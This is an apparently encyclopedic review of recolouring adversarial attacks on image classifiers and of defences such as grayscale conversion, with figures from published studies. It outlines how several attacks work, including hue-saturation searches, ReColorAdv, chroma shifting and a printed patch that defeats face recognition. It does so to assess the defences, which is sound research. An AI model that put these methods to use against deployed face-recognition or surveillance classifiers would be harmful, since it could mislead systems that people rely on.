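# Grayscale inputs, colour constancy preprocessing and colour-equivariant networks as defences against recolouring attacks

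## Recolouring attacks and the ways a classifier can ignore colour

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "frog" or "truck". A recolouring attack changes the picture's colours, but not its shapes or layout, so that the classifier returns a wrong label for an object a person still recognises. A blue frog is still plainly a frog, so an obvious defence is to make the classifier depend less on colour. Researchers have done this by removing colour from the input, by correcting it, and by designing networks on which a colour change has either no effect or an effect known in advance. These defences usually make some objects harder to classify, because colour is sometimes the best evidence available. A lemon and a lime, for example, have much the same shape.

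Recolouring produces one kind of adversarial example, an input x′ that someone has altered so that a classifier g gives it a different label from the original x, so g(x′) ≠ g(x). The threat model is the set of alterations the attacker is allowed to make. Most research uses pixel noise as its threat model, where the attacker may change each pixel value by a different small amount, commonly no more than 8 levels out of 255. The usual defence, adversarial training, generates such noisy pictures during training and teaches the network to label them correctly.

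Turning a frog blue far exceeds any such budget. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) drops the budget and requires only that a human see the same object in x′ as in x. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) adds a stricter condition, that people should rate the altered pictures about as genuine as untouched ones. A recolouring attack needs to meet only the looser condition, which is the one that matters wherever no person inspects the picture.

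Recolouring attacks also depend on what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access has the network's architecture and all its parameters, and can compute gradients, which show how to change each input number to make the right label less likely. *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (2023) applies this to colour by treating hue and saturation shifts as continuous parameters that gradient descent can tune. If the defender adds a preprocessing step before the network, an adaptive attacker knows about it and optimises against both together. An attacker without this knowledge can still submit pictures and see the labels that come back, which is enough for the simplest recolouring attack.

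### Colour in numbers

A digital picture stores three numbers for each pixel, the amounts of red, green and blue (RGB). A standard grayscale image keeps one weighted sum of the three, the luma:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

BT.601, the International Telecommunication Union's standard for encoding television signals (ITU, 2011), gives these weights. OpenCV's *Color conversions*, a reference page for a widely used open-source vision library, has the same formula. Chroma is the colour information that a grayscale image discards. Two more numbers, proportional to R − Y and B − Y, are enough to encode it.

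HSV describes the same pixel by hue, saturation and value. Value is the largest of R, G and B. Saturation, or colourfulness, is the gap between the largest and smallest of the three, divided by the largest, so any grey has a saturation of zero. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. HSL keeps hue but replaces value with lightness, the mean of the largest and smallest, and scales saturation differently.

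Value, lightness and luma are different measures of brightness, and a change of hue can alter luma while leaving the other two fixed. An orange pixel with RGB values (200, 120, 40) has a value of 200, a lightness of 120 and a luma of about 135. Rotating its hue by 120° gives (40, 200, 120), a green with the same value and lightness but a luma of 143. Another 120° gives (120, 40, 200), a violet with a luma of only 82. Changing saturation can shift luma even more. Pure red turns white when its saturation is reduced to zero at constant value, and its luma rises from 76 to 255. An attacker who changes hue and saturation while holding value fixed therefore also changes the grayscale version of the picture, sometimes by a lot.

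None of these scales matches human perception closely. CIELUV, a colour space from 1976, matches it better. It has one coordinate for lightness, L, from 0 to 100, and two for chroma, arranged so that the distance between two colours roughly reflects how different they look.

### A search over two numbers

Hosseini and Poovendran started from a finding in psychology, the shape bias: people sort objects by shape more than by colour. They reasoned that a classifier ought then to cope with the right object in the wrong colour. To test this they shifted the hue of every pixel by one common amount a and the saturation of every pixel by one common amount b. With both quantities scaled to run from 0 to 1, each pixel becomes

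H′ = (H + a) mod 1, S′ = S + b (clipped to lie between 0 and 1), V′ = V.

Shifting all the pixels by the same amount keeps the picture smooth, as if someone had moved the hue and saturation sliders in a photo editor. An attacker could also scramble each pixel's hue separately without changing the value channel, but the result would be visibly noisy.

The attacker searches for a and b by trial and error, stopping when the classifier's label changes or after N = 1,000 trials. On trial i, counting from 0, the attacker draws a at random from the whole colour wheel and b at random from the interval between −i/N and i/N, then recolours the picture and asks the classifier for a label. The interval for b has zero width on the first trial and widens steadily, so the early trials change almost only the hue, and the attacker tends to find a mild saturation shift before trying drained or garish ones.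 The search uses no gradients. With only two numbers to choose, a thousand guesses cover the possibilities fairly densely.

The attack targeted VGG16, a convolutional network design from 2014, using pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network correctly labelled 93.6% of the untouched test pictures and 5.7% of the attacked ones. For over 14% of the pictures, the first trial, a single random hue shift, was enough to cause an error.

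Those results also show why average accuracy under colour shifts is a poor guide to security. One random hue shift left the label unchanged on about 85% of pictures, but when each picture was given a thousand random shifts, almost none kept its label through all of them. More recently, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, measured average accuracy under hue shifts. They rotated the hue of pictures from ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 classes, and plotted the accuracy of several ResNet-34 networks at each angle. An ordinary network lost accuracy sharply at certain angles. Accuracy held steady at all angles for a network they had trained partly to imitate a classifier for event cameras, which are sensors that record only changes in brightness. This is good evidence about how much each network relies on hue, but the test rotates every picture by the same angle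 instead of finding the worst angle for each one.

Training against pixel noise did not protect against recolouring. Hosseini and Poovendran ran their search on a noise-robust network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained, then the state of the art, and its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. A VGG16 that saw randomly recoloured copies throughout training did much better, with 69.1% accuracy under the same search and 89.9% on untouched pictures. Training this way takes little extra work, so a defence that removes or restructures colour has to be compared with it as well as with an undefended network. Hosseini and Poovendran suspected, reasonably, that the retrained network would still be vulnerable to other alterations that preserve the object.

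The hue-and-saturation search succeeded much less often in a later retest. Fazlija and colleagues ran it on an ImageNet ResNet-50 adversarially trained against pixel noise, and it succeeded on 14.2% of 2,966 pictures. They had chosen those pictures partly because the network classified them correctly with the highest confidence, so the figure probably understates how often the search would work on ordinary pictures. The gap between the 2018 and 2025 results shouldn't be read as progress in defence, because the networks, image sizes and selection of pictures all differ.

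People also noticed the changes, so the recolourings were not imperceptible. On a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), 74 participants gave the recoloured pictures an average of −1.06 and the untouched ones 0.92. A recolouring still succeeds, though, if people recognise a lizard in the wrong colour as a lizard.

### One smooth mapping for every colour

Green skies and purple grass were also what bothered Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, about the earlier method. Their own attack, ReColorAdv, aims for changes that a viewer would hardly notice. It replaces the two sliders with a general colour mapping f, which takes any colour to some new colour, and applies the same f to every pixel:

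(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Pixels that start the same colour must therefore end up the same colour, wherever they are in the image, so the attacker cannot redden a brown dog without also reddening an equally brown floor. Object boundaries and shading are mostly preserved, and Laidlaw and Feizi argue that this lets the attacker change each pixel more than an attack that adds noise could before anyone notices.

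The attack defines f on a lattice of points in colour space, so an optimiser can adjust f by changing where each point goes. In CIELUV, the lattice had 16 steps in lightness and 32 in each chroma dimension, or 16,384 points in all. A colour between lattice points lies in a small box with eight lattice points as its corners. Trilinear interpolation gives its new position as a weighted average of the corners' new positions, with nearer corners counting for more.

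The lattice has far more points than the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph, which leaves the mapping so much freedom that keeping the picture natural depends mostly on two restraints. One is a bound on each colour dimension. In RGB, no lattice point may move by more than 0.1 of the full range along any axis, which is about 25 levels out of 255, compared with the usual 8 for noise. In CIELUV, lightness may change by at most 6 units, and the two chroma dimensions also have limits.

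The other restraint is a penalty on roughness. For every pair of neighbouring lattice points g and h, the attacker pays

‖(f(g) − g) − (f(h) − h)‖,

which is the difference between the two displacements. If the mapping lightens green, it should lighten yellow-green too. The coarse lattice in lightness serves the same purpose: with more steps there, Laidlaw and Feizi found, the attack could turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

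ReColorAdv needs white-box access. The attacker minimises a loss with two terms. The first falls as the classifier's score for the correct label drops relative to the highest score for any other label, and the second is the roughness penalty multiplied by 0.05. At each step the attacker backpropagates the loss through the classifier to the lattice, uses the gradient to move the lattice points, and clips any that have gone past the bound. After 300 steps the attacker keeps the mapping that gave the lowest loss.

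This attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 3.0% in CIELUV and to 5.9% in RGB. With 100 steps instead of 300, accuracy fell to 4.4% and 8.2% respectively. The choice of colour space also matters. The conversion from RGB to HSV has abrupt jumps in its derivative, which hinder gradient methods, so Laidlaw and Feizi used an approximation. The HSV attack then left 2.1% accuracy, compared with 4.4% for CIELUV in the same comparison, but HSV distance is a poor measure of what a viewer will notice.

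A hue shift is mathematically one possible f, but ReColorAdv's bounds rule out most hue shifts, so the attack is not simply a stronger version of the hue-and-saturation search. Turning the orange pixel above green moves its red channel by 160 levels, and ReColorAdv in RGB allows about 25. The hue-and-saturation search makes large changes that shift all hues together, whereas ReColorAdv makes small changes that can differ from colour to colour. A defence tailored to one attack therefore won't necessarily work against the other. For example, a network that ignores every rotation of the colour wheel may still fail when an attacker shifts the reds slightly one way and the greens another.

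*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) reports newer figures on ReColorAdv for a larger CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-28-10. Its accuracy under ReColorAdv was 44.9% after adversarial training against pixel noise alone, and between 68% and 72%, depending on the method, after fine-tuning that included ReColorAdv. In 2019, the ResNet-32 that Laidlaw and Feizi trained against their own attack reached 45.8%. Some of that improvement is probably real, but Dai and colleagues evaluated with 20 attack steps where Laidlaw and Feizi used 300, and a shorter attack makes a defence look stronger.

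Both attacks are global, meaning they apply one colour mapping to the whole image. Spatially varying attacks, some of which Fazlija and colleagues also tested, apply different mappings to different regions.

### Invariance, equivariance and four designs

Write T for a colour change from some fixed family, such as the rotations of hue, and F for the classifier. F is invariant to the family if

F(T x) = F(x)

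for every picture x and every T in the family. An attacker confined to that family can then achieve nothing, because the label cannot move. The cost follows from the same equation. If two pictures differ only by some T in the family, F must give them the same label, so a classifier invariant to every hue rotation cannot use hue to tell a lemon from a lime on the same grey table.

Equivariance is a weaker demand, and it concerns the features inside the network, Φ, before the final decision:

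Φ(T x) = T′ Φ(x)

Here T′ is a known rearrangement of the features that corresponds to T. (Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing.) Suppose a layer produces three feature maps, one for each of the hue shifts 0°, 120° and 240°. Rotating the picture's hue by 120° produces the same three maps, each moved along by one place. The order of the maps still records the original hue, and later layers can use it to recognise a lemon. Group pooling, which takes the maximum or the mean over the three maps, discards the order and turns equivariance into invariance. Without this or a similar step, the label can still change with the hue, so equivariance alone does not block recolouring attacks.

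Four designs apply these ideas. Grayscale conversion replaces each pixel with its luma, which makes the classifier invariant to any change of chroma that leaves luma unchanged, though ReColorAdv still defeated the grayscale models that Laidlaw and Feizi trained. Colour constancy preprocessing estimates the colour of the light in the scene and removes it, so that a white wall appears white under both a yellow lamp and a blue sky. Colour-invariant features are quantities computed from the pixels, such as ratios, in which a modelled change of lighting cancels out. Hue-equivariant convolutions keep the colour information. A lifting layer at the front of the network produces one feature map for each hue shift in a fixed set, and later layers preserve the order of those maps. The designer chooses whether to pool them at the end.

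## Grayscale conversion

Grayscale conversion is the simplest of the four designs because the classifier receives only luma. Its success against a recolouring attack depends on how much the attack changes each pixel's luma, which the luma formula gives exactly.

### What the conversion deletes

Write a pixel's colour as c = (R, G, B), with each channel running from 0 to 1, and put the three weights into a vector w = (0.299, 0.587, 0.114). Luma is then the dot product Y = w · c. An attacker who adds d = (dR, dG, dB) to the pixel changes its luma by

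ΔY = w · d = 0.299 dR + 0.587 dG + 0.114 dB.

Grayscale conversion keeps only the luma component of a colour change, ΔY = 0.299ΔR + 0.587ΔG + 0.114ΔB. If ΔY is zero, the conversion removes the change completely. For example, raising red by 0.1 while lowering green by about 0.051 leaves the grayscale image unchanged, but raising both by 0.1 increases luma by about 0.089. The changes for which ΔY is zero form a plane in the three-dimensional space of colour changes, so the conversion removes two of the attacker's three independent directions and leaves one.

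Grayscale conversion leaves an attacker only one of the three colour directions, but more than a third of the original freedom. The luma weights are positive and add up to one, so an attacker who can shift each channel by up to ε can still shift luma by ε by moving all three channels the same way. The usual noise budget of 8 levels per channel therefore still allows a change of 8 levels in luma, and the 25 levels that ReColorAdv allows in RGB still allow a change of 25.

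The conversion doesn't hide the gradient from a white-box attacker either, who can place the weighted sum in front of the network and backpropagate through both. If ℓ is the attacker's loss and Y is luma, the chain rule gives ∂ℓ/∂R = 0.299 ∂ℓ/∂Y, with 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue. All three derivatives have the same sign, so following the gradient lightens or darkens the pixel. Rounding luma to whole levels would make the derivative zero almost everywhere, but the attacker can leave out the rounding during optimisation and restore it at the end.

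### Hue shifts that reach the grayscale picture

Grayscale conversion is invariant only to hue changes that hold luma constant, although *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023), which proposes one of the hue-equivariant designs, describes grayscale images as giving invariance to hue variations. The orange pixel's hue changes altered its luma, and vivid colours shift further. Pure red, (1, 0, 0), has a luma of 0.299. Rotating its hue by 120° gives pure green, with a luma of 0.587, and another 120° gives pure blue, with a luma of 0.114. All three colours have a value and saturation of 1 in HSV, but the green's luma is about five times the blue's.

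A hue shift can even remove an object from the grayscale picture. Suppose a bright green shape, (0, 1, 0), sits on a dark blue background, (0, 0, 0.51). Their lumas are 0.587 and 0.058, so the shape stands out. Rotating every hue by 240° turns the shape red, (1, 0, 0), and the background dark green, (0, 0.51, 0), and both then have a luma of 0.299. A person with ordinary colour vision sees a red shape on a green background, but the classifier receives a uniform grey rectangle. A grayscale classifier is therefore worse off against this particular recolouring than a colour classifier, which could still find the edge. Photographs rarely consist of two flat colours, so an attacker will seldom erase an object outright, but a hue shift can still weaken or reverse edges throughout a picture.

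Other grayscale conversions behave differently. The plain mean, (R + G + B)/3, is 1/3 for pure red, green and blue. More generally, rotating colours about the grey axis, the line from black to white on which R = G = B, does not change their mean, because the mean depends only on a colour's position along that axis, which the rotation preserves.

The hue slider in HSV matches a rotation about the grey axis only at multiples of 120°, where both just reorder the channels. At 60°, the slider turns red into yellow, (1, 1, 0), which raises the mean of the three channels from 1/3 to 2/3. A 60° rotation about the grey axis turns red into (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), which keeps the mean at 1/3. But picture files can't store a negative blue value, and clipping it to zero raises the mean to 4/9. The mean is therefore exactly invariant only for colours that stay within range when rotated, which excludes the most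 vivid ones.

A defender concerned only with Hosseini and Poovendran's hue-and-saturation search could give the classifier just the HSV value channel. The search keeps value fixed, so it would have no effect apart from rounding errors. But the network could not distinguish pure red, yellow and white, and an attacker who knew about the defence would change value. Each grayscale conversion blocks only the recolourings that preserve its own measure of brightness, so an attacker can use others.

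### ReColorAdv against grayscale networks

In 2019, Laidlaw and Feizi tested grayscale conversion as a defence by adding it to a ResNet-32 as a preprocessing step. They trained two versions on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with adversarial training against ReColorAdv. For the adversarial version, they trained an already trained network for 50 more epochs, or passes through the data, on batches in which half the images were attacked and half were untouched.

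They then attacked both versions, and the corresponding colour networks, with ReColorAdv, additive noise of up to 8 levels per channel, and StAdv, which warps a picture by moving its pixels slightly along a smooth flow. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that each network still labelled correctly.

| Network | No attack | ReColorAdv (CIELUV) | ReColorAdv (RGB) | Noise | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
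| Colour | 92.2 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Grayscale | 88.3 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Colour, trained against ReColorAdv | 88.7 | 45.8 | 43.5 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Grayscale, trained against ReColorAdv | 85.8 | 38.9 | 40.8 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

Without adversarial training, grayscale conversion lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 3.9 points. It raised accuracy by 1.1 points under the CIELUV attack and lowered it by 0.6 under the RGB attack, so it had no practical benefit. With adversarial training, the grayscale network did worse than the colour network on every measure. Its lower clean accuracy explains only part of the gap, because under the CIELUV attack the colour network kept 52% of its clean accuracy and the grayscale network kept 45%. A shorter attack of 100 steps produced the same ordering, with 50.2% for colour and 42.0% for grayscale.

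Grayscale conversion limits the attacker to changes in luma. Laidlaw and Feizi had expected that this might help, but luma changes are still enough for an attack. For a mid-grey pixel, the 6 units of lightness allowed in CIELUV come to about 15 levels out of 255, nearly twice the usual noise budget.

ReColorAdv also optimises its mapping in colour, before the conversion to grayscale. Suppose a red jacket and a green hedge have the same luma, and so convert to the same grey. ReColorAdv can darken the reds and lighten the greens, which gives the two areas different greys. No brightness curve applied to the grayscale image could do this, because a curve maps equal greys to equal greys. A recolouring that applies the same mapping to every pixel can therefore change the brightness of the grayscale image by different amounts in different regions.

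The drop under adversarial training is harder to explain. One plausible reason is that a colour network can use both chroma and luma, and ReColorAdv's bounds limit how far the attacker can corrupt either. A grayscale network can use only luma.

A colour ResNet-32 that Laidlaw and Feizi trained only against additive noise is a better comparison for a defender who can give up only a fixed amount of accuracy. It scored 84.8% on untouched pictures, one point less than the adversarially trained grayscale network. Under the CIELUV attack it scored 50.6%, almost 12 points more than the grayscale network, although its training included no recoloured pictures. These are small networks from 2019, and the larger colour network of Dai and colleagues did better still, though against a shorter attack.

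### An attack that leaves luma alone

Grayscale conversion looks much stronger against the attack that Aydin, Sen and colleagues devised in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021). They wanted changes that people would overlook, and human vision is less sensitive to errors in colour than in brightness. Image and video compression has long exploited this by storing chroma more coarsely than luma.

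The attack converts the picture to YUV, which has one luma channel, Y, and two chroma channels, U and V. It leaves Y unchanged and replaces each pixel's U and V with the values found a small displacement (Δi, Δj) away, averaging the four nearest pixels when that point falls between them. The attacker chooses a displacement for each pixel, so the recolouring can vary across the image. The result resembles a slightly misaligned colour print, with sharp outlines and colours that bleed across them. Every step is differentiable, so a white-box attacker can tune all the displacements by gradient descent.

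On CIFAR-10 the attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 98.1% of the test pictures that remained after Aydin and colleagues removed 1,467 of the 10,000 for having too little colour to shift. Limiting each displacement to less than one pixel in each direction reduced the success rate to 88.8%. Adversarial training against noise gave limited protection. The unrestricted attack fooled three networks trained this way on 67%, 73% and 95% of pictures.

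A grayscale classifier should be immune to the attack, because the attacked picture has the same Y as the original at every pixel and the conversion keeps only Y. The network therefore receives the same input and must return the same label. Aydin and colleagues accept that conversion could serve as a defence but report no experiment on it, and this argument does not need one.

The guarantee has a small gap at the edge of the colour range. For instance, a pixel with luma 200 and the chroma of pure blue would need a blue channel value of 426. An image file stores values only up to 255, and clipping the blue channel to that limit lowers the luma to about 181. Colour shifts that push values out of range therefore change the grayscale image, so the guarantee covers only shifts that stay within it.

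Aydin and colleagues object that grayscale conversion reduces accuracy too much. They report that accuracy on unattacked pictures fell from 93.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10, and from 92.6% to 79.5% on a set of larger photographs from an adversarial-attack competition at the 2017 NIPS conference. However, they do not describe any retraining on grayscale pictures, and their CIFAR-10 drop is nearly twice the 3.9 points that Laidlaw and Feizi measured with a network trained on grayscale from the start. The architectures differ, so the comparison is rough, but the larger drops are probably due partly to testing on grayscale pictures a network that was trained on colour ones.

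Converting inputs to grayscale can sharply reduce the accuracy of a network trained on colour pictures. When Kihara and colleagues fed grayscale ImageNet pictures to existing networks in 2026, the accuracy of one adversarially trained network fell from 66.0% to 49.5%. Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, used grayscale conversion as one of their attacks on the commercial image classifiers of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. As a remedy, they propose including some grayscale pictures in training. A defender who converts every input should train only on grayscale pictures. Even then, some accuracy is permanently lost, mostly on colour-diagnostic classes, which colour helps to recognise.

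Another way to avoid the mismatch is to add colour back to the grayscale picture. In *Rethinking the Design of Backdoor Triggers and Adversarial Perturbations*, Jiang, Li and colleagues include grayscaling and colorization among the defences they designed against their own attack, which shifts every pixel's colour by the same amount. If the colouring program uses only luma and adds nothing random, two pictures with equal luma are guaranteed to get the same colours and so the same label, as with plain grayscale. The défence also has the same weakness as plain grayscale, because a change in luma passes through the colouring program to the classifier.

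Grayscale conversion is therefore a complete defence against attackers who leave the luma of every pixel unchanged, whether they shift colours globally or region by region. It offers no guarantee against attackers who can change luma, and the ReColorAdv results show that it gives little protection against them in practice. An adaptive attacker would choose to change luma. Aydin and colleagues suggest getting past the conversion by adding a limited change to luma or by combining their attack with ordinary noise.

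Grayscale conversion forces the attacker to make changes that people notice more easily. Aydin and colleagues showed 77 participants pairs of pictures and asked whether the second was identical to the first or slightly distorted. Participants answered "the same" for 87% of the identical pairs, 78% of the pairs with shifted chroma, and 51% of the pairs in which StAdv had warped the whole picture, including luma. Pushing an attacker from chroma into luma therefore raises the chance of discovery, but only if a person checks the pictures.

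### Faces and pedestrians

Face recognition networks lose almost no accuracy when trained on grayscale images. Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023), in *What's color got to do with it?*, trained networks to judge whether two photographs show the same person, using colour and grayscale copies of the same pictures. A deep ResNet-101 averaged 97.45% across five standard tests after colour training and 97.48% after grayscale training, a difference well within chance. The shallower ResNet-18 lost a quarter of a percentage point with grayscale training. The test photographs were mostly in colour, which the grayscale-trained networks had not encountered in training.

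The colour-trained matchers had learned to ignore most of the colour. When Bhatta and colleagues cut the first layer of a ResNet-50 from 64 filters to one, that filter learned something close to a grayscale conversion, and average accuracy fell only from 97.28% to 97.25%. Skin colour in photographs from the web varies so much with lighting and camera that it is a weak cue to identity. Bhatta and colleagues tested no attacks, but their results suggest that grayscale input can protect a face system completely from chroma-only attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. This protection probably adds little, since such attacks should have little effect on a network that relies mostly on brightness.

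A more recent attack on face recognition uses no colour. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, designed a grey pattern to print out and wear on the forehead. They had no access to the internals of ArcFace, the face-matching network they attacked. They built the pattern from soft elliptical blobs, keeping at each step the blob that most reduced ArcFace's similarity score for two photographs of the same person. When the finished patch was added digitally to photographs, ArcFace rejected 80.7% of genuine matches. FaceNet, a matcher they had not used to design the patch, rejected 86.4%.

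This patch attack doesn't recolour the image, but it shows how much an attacker can do in the channel that grayscale conversion keeps. A grey pixel has R = G = B and the luma weights add up to one, so the conversion leaves the patch unchanged. Allowing colour in the patch weakened the attack, to 70.1% on ArcFace and 58.2% on FaceNet. Colour may have made the search harder by adding more possible blobs to try, so the result doesn't prove that a colour patch has to be worse.

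Person re-identification, which matches pedestrians across surveillance cameras, is a harder case because the colour of someone's clothes is an important clue. Researchers in this field have tended to keep colour inputs and mix grayscale pictures into the training data, hoping the network will rely less on colour. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *A Person Re-identification Data Augmentation Method with Adversarial Defense Effect*, converted 5% of their training pictures to grayscale. They tested the network on attacks computed for a different model and measured how often the top-ranked match was the right person. The rate was 0.2% without any defence. Shrinking and re-enlarging each picture before matching, which disrupts fine noise, raised it to 63.5%, and adding the grayscale training raised it to 77.4%.

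That benefit was much smaller against white-box attacks. In *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence*, Gong, Huang and Chen (2021) replaced one or two colour channels with grayscale or sketch versions in some training images. Under three white-box attacks, the rate of correct top matches rose from 13.2% to 18.3%, from 17.6% to 18.0% and from 14.2% to 17.1%. Their full defence scored between 61% and 86%, but it also changes the training images in other ways and repeatedly rescales the input, and rescaling gave the largest gain for two of the three attacks. In both studies the attacker could still attack the network through all three channels, so neither shows how well a re-identification network would perform if it saw only grayscale.

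Many surveillance systems also compare colour pictures with infrared ones, which contain no colour. To attack these systems, Gong, Zhong and colleagues (*Cross-Modality Perturbation Synergy Attack for Person Re-identification*, NeurIPS 2024) optimise a single noise pattern that can be added to any picture and is limited to 8 levels in their standard setting. While optimising it, they convert pictures to grayscale at random, using the standard luma weights, so that the pattern has to work with and without colour. Bian, Liu and colleagues (*Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification*, 2025) pursue the same aim for attackers who don't know whether the target system uses one type of image or several. An attacker who prepares in this way doesn't need to know whether the defender converts pictures to grayscale.

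## Accuracy lost when colour is removed

Published figures for the accuracy lost to grayscale conversion range from almost nothing to 75 percentage points. Much of that range comes from mixing two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers train a network on colour pictures and test it on grayscale copies. In the other, they train one network on colour pictures and another on grayscale pictures, test each on the kind of picture it was trained on, and compare the results. The second experiment measures the accuracy a defender would lose, because a defender can retrain the network on grayscale pictures.

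Write A(colour, grey) for the accuracy of a network trained on colour pictures and tested on grayscale ones, and likewise for the other combinations. The loss in the first experiment then splits into two parts:

A(colour, colour) − A(colour, grey) = [A(colour, colour) − A(grey, grey)] + [A(grey, grey) − A(colour, grey)]

The first bracket is the accuracy that colour adds on the task. The second is the accuracy lost because the network's training data contained few grayscale images. Retraining on grayscale images removes only the second loss.

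### Which classes depend on colour

The clearest breakdown by class comes from the first kind of experiment. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) converted ImageNet's validation images to grayscale and gave them to GoogLeNet, a 2014 network trained on colour images. They reported results for groups of classes in ImageNet's hierarchy. The score fell by 67 points for dishes, 60 for fruits and 43 for vegetables, but by only 3 for wheeled vehicles, and it did not change for seats or electronic equipment. The network mostly mistook the grey food for non-food items, such as tableware, cookware and fish.

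Alsallakh and colleagues call these scores precision, the share of pictures labelled as fruit that really show fruit, but the scores may instead be recall, the share of fruit pictures that the network labels as fruit. The errors the paper describes, with fruit labelled as tableware, would mainly lower recall. The difference between food and vehicles is so large that it probably holds on either measure.

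Accuracy on man-made objects usually fell little, because their colours varied widely in the training pictures and the network had to rely on other features. It fell much more for objects that nearly always appeared in one colour, by 84 points for lifeboats, 58 for tennis balls, 48 for jack-o'-lanterns and 42 for lipsticks. Some of these have distinctive shapes, and a network could presumably learn to recognise a lifeboat without its colour, but GoogLeNet relied on colour because it worked. A large drop therefore shows that the network used colour, but doesn't prove that the class can't be recognised without it. Alsallakh and colleagues think colour is necessary for some classes, including green snakes.

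They also found that, at an intermediate layer of the network, the unit most relevant to strawberries responded to red objects. The next two responded to dots and bumps, and the fourth to natural objects with a triangular outline. Neither grayscale nor unripe strawberries activated the first unit, and the network often misclassified both.

Natural categories other than food are also affected. De and Pedersen's *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* cites earlier work by Buhrmester and colleagues, who concluded that deer, foxes, rabbits, beavers and landscapes depend heavily on colour. For the animals, some of the useful colour may come from the grass or forest behind them.

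### Wrong colours and missing colours

Psychologists had already found a similar difference in people. In 1999 James Tanaka and Lynn Presnell found that colour helps people recognise colour-diagnostic objects such as fruit, but has little effect on objects such as aeroplanes. People named objects fastest in their usual colours, slower in grayscale and slowest in the wrong colours.

Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, repeated the design with neural networks. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each of six collections of colour pictures, then tested it on the originals, on grayscale copies and on wrongly coloured copies. They made the wrong colours by moving green into the red channel, blue into the green channel and red into the blue channel, which turns a red strawberry blue. This is exactly a 240° hue rotation, so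 Hosseini and Poovendran's search can also try it. The table gives the percentage of pictures each network labelled correctly.

| Collection | Original | Grayscale | Wrong colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers (102 classes) | 92.0 | 16.9 | 9.7 |
| Birds (200 classes) | 61.4 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 59.1 | 29.9 | 22.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 40.9 | 19.4 | 15.5 |
| Cats and dogs (37 breeds) | 68.6 | 47.8 | 31.8 |
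| STL-10 (10 classes) | 70.3 | 64.1 | 52.5 |

Wrong colours reduced accuracy more than missing colours on all six collections. Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016) had found the same with 10,000 ImageNet pictures in *Colorful Image Colorization*. A VGG16 trained on colour pictures correctly labelled 68.3% of the originals, 52.7% of the grayscale copies and 41.0% of the copies given the chroma of another, randomly chosen picture.

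One plausible reason is that a grey strawberry fails to activate the units that respond to red, while a blue one also activates units that count as evidence for something else. Grayscale copies may also be closer than channel-switched ones to what the network saw in training, as Singh and colleagues suggest, because grayscale conversion changes the brightness histograms of the three channels less than channel switching does.

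Putting a grayscale conversion in front of an existing network is not a reasonable defence. The flower network's accuracy of 16.9% is better than 9.7%, but both are too low to be usable. The comparison also overstates the benefit of the conversion, because a 240° rotation changes luma too, and an attacker could choose the worst rotation for each picture.

Guessing the missing colours recovers part of the loss. Zhang and colleagues tested their program for colouring old photographs by running VGG16 on its output. Accuracy rose from 52.7% on grayscale pictures to 56.0% on the recoloured ones, and a program by Larsson and colleagues reached 59.4%. Even with the better of these 2016 programs, a defence that removes colour and then restores it would have lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures by about 9 points. Newer colouring programs may do better.

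The accuracy lost depends on how a network is trained as well as on what it has to recognise. When Singh and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, accuracy on grayscale flowers rose from 16.9% to 64.8%. Adding random changes of hue, saturation, contrast and brightness during training raised it to 78.8%. In their most elaborate version, they also switched channels at random, then finished training on ordinary colour pictures. This network scored 97.2% on the original flowers, 96.2% on the wrongly coloured ones and 85.4% on the grayscale ones.

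Recognising flowers therefore depends on their true hues far less than the first network's collapse in accuracy suggests. Boundaries between petals and leaves of different colours are still visible in a wrongly coloured picture, but some disappear in grayscale. This may be one reason why the last network did worse on grayscale pictures than on wrongly coloured ones, though its training on switched channels may also have contributed. The trade-off was worse for birds. The same training raised accuracy on the wrongly coloured pictures from 17.6% to 69.9%, but lowered accuracy on the originals from 77.4% to 71.5%.

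### How people compare

People recognise common objects almost as accurately in grayscale as in colour. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (*Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, 2017) showed three observers 1,280 pictures each, half in colour and half in grayscale. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise to limit further processing, and the observer then chose one of 16 categories. Observers were on average 1.88 percentage points less accurate in grayscale, a difference that was not statistically significant. Three networks from 2012 to 2014, all trained on colour images, lost an average of 4.81 points, and the oldest, AlexNet, lost more than 7.

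The 16 categories included cars, chairs, keyboards, dogs and elephants, but no fruit, vegetables or flowers, so the experiment provides little evidence about colour-diagnostic objects. Three observers, one of them an author of the study, are also too few to rule out an accuracy loss of a few points.

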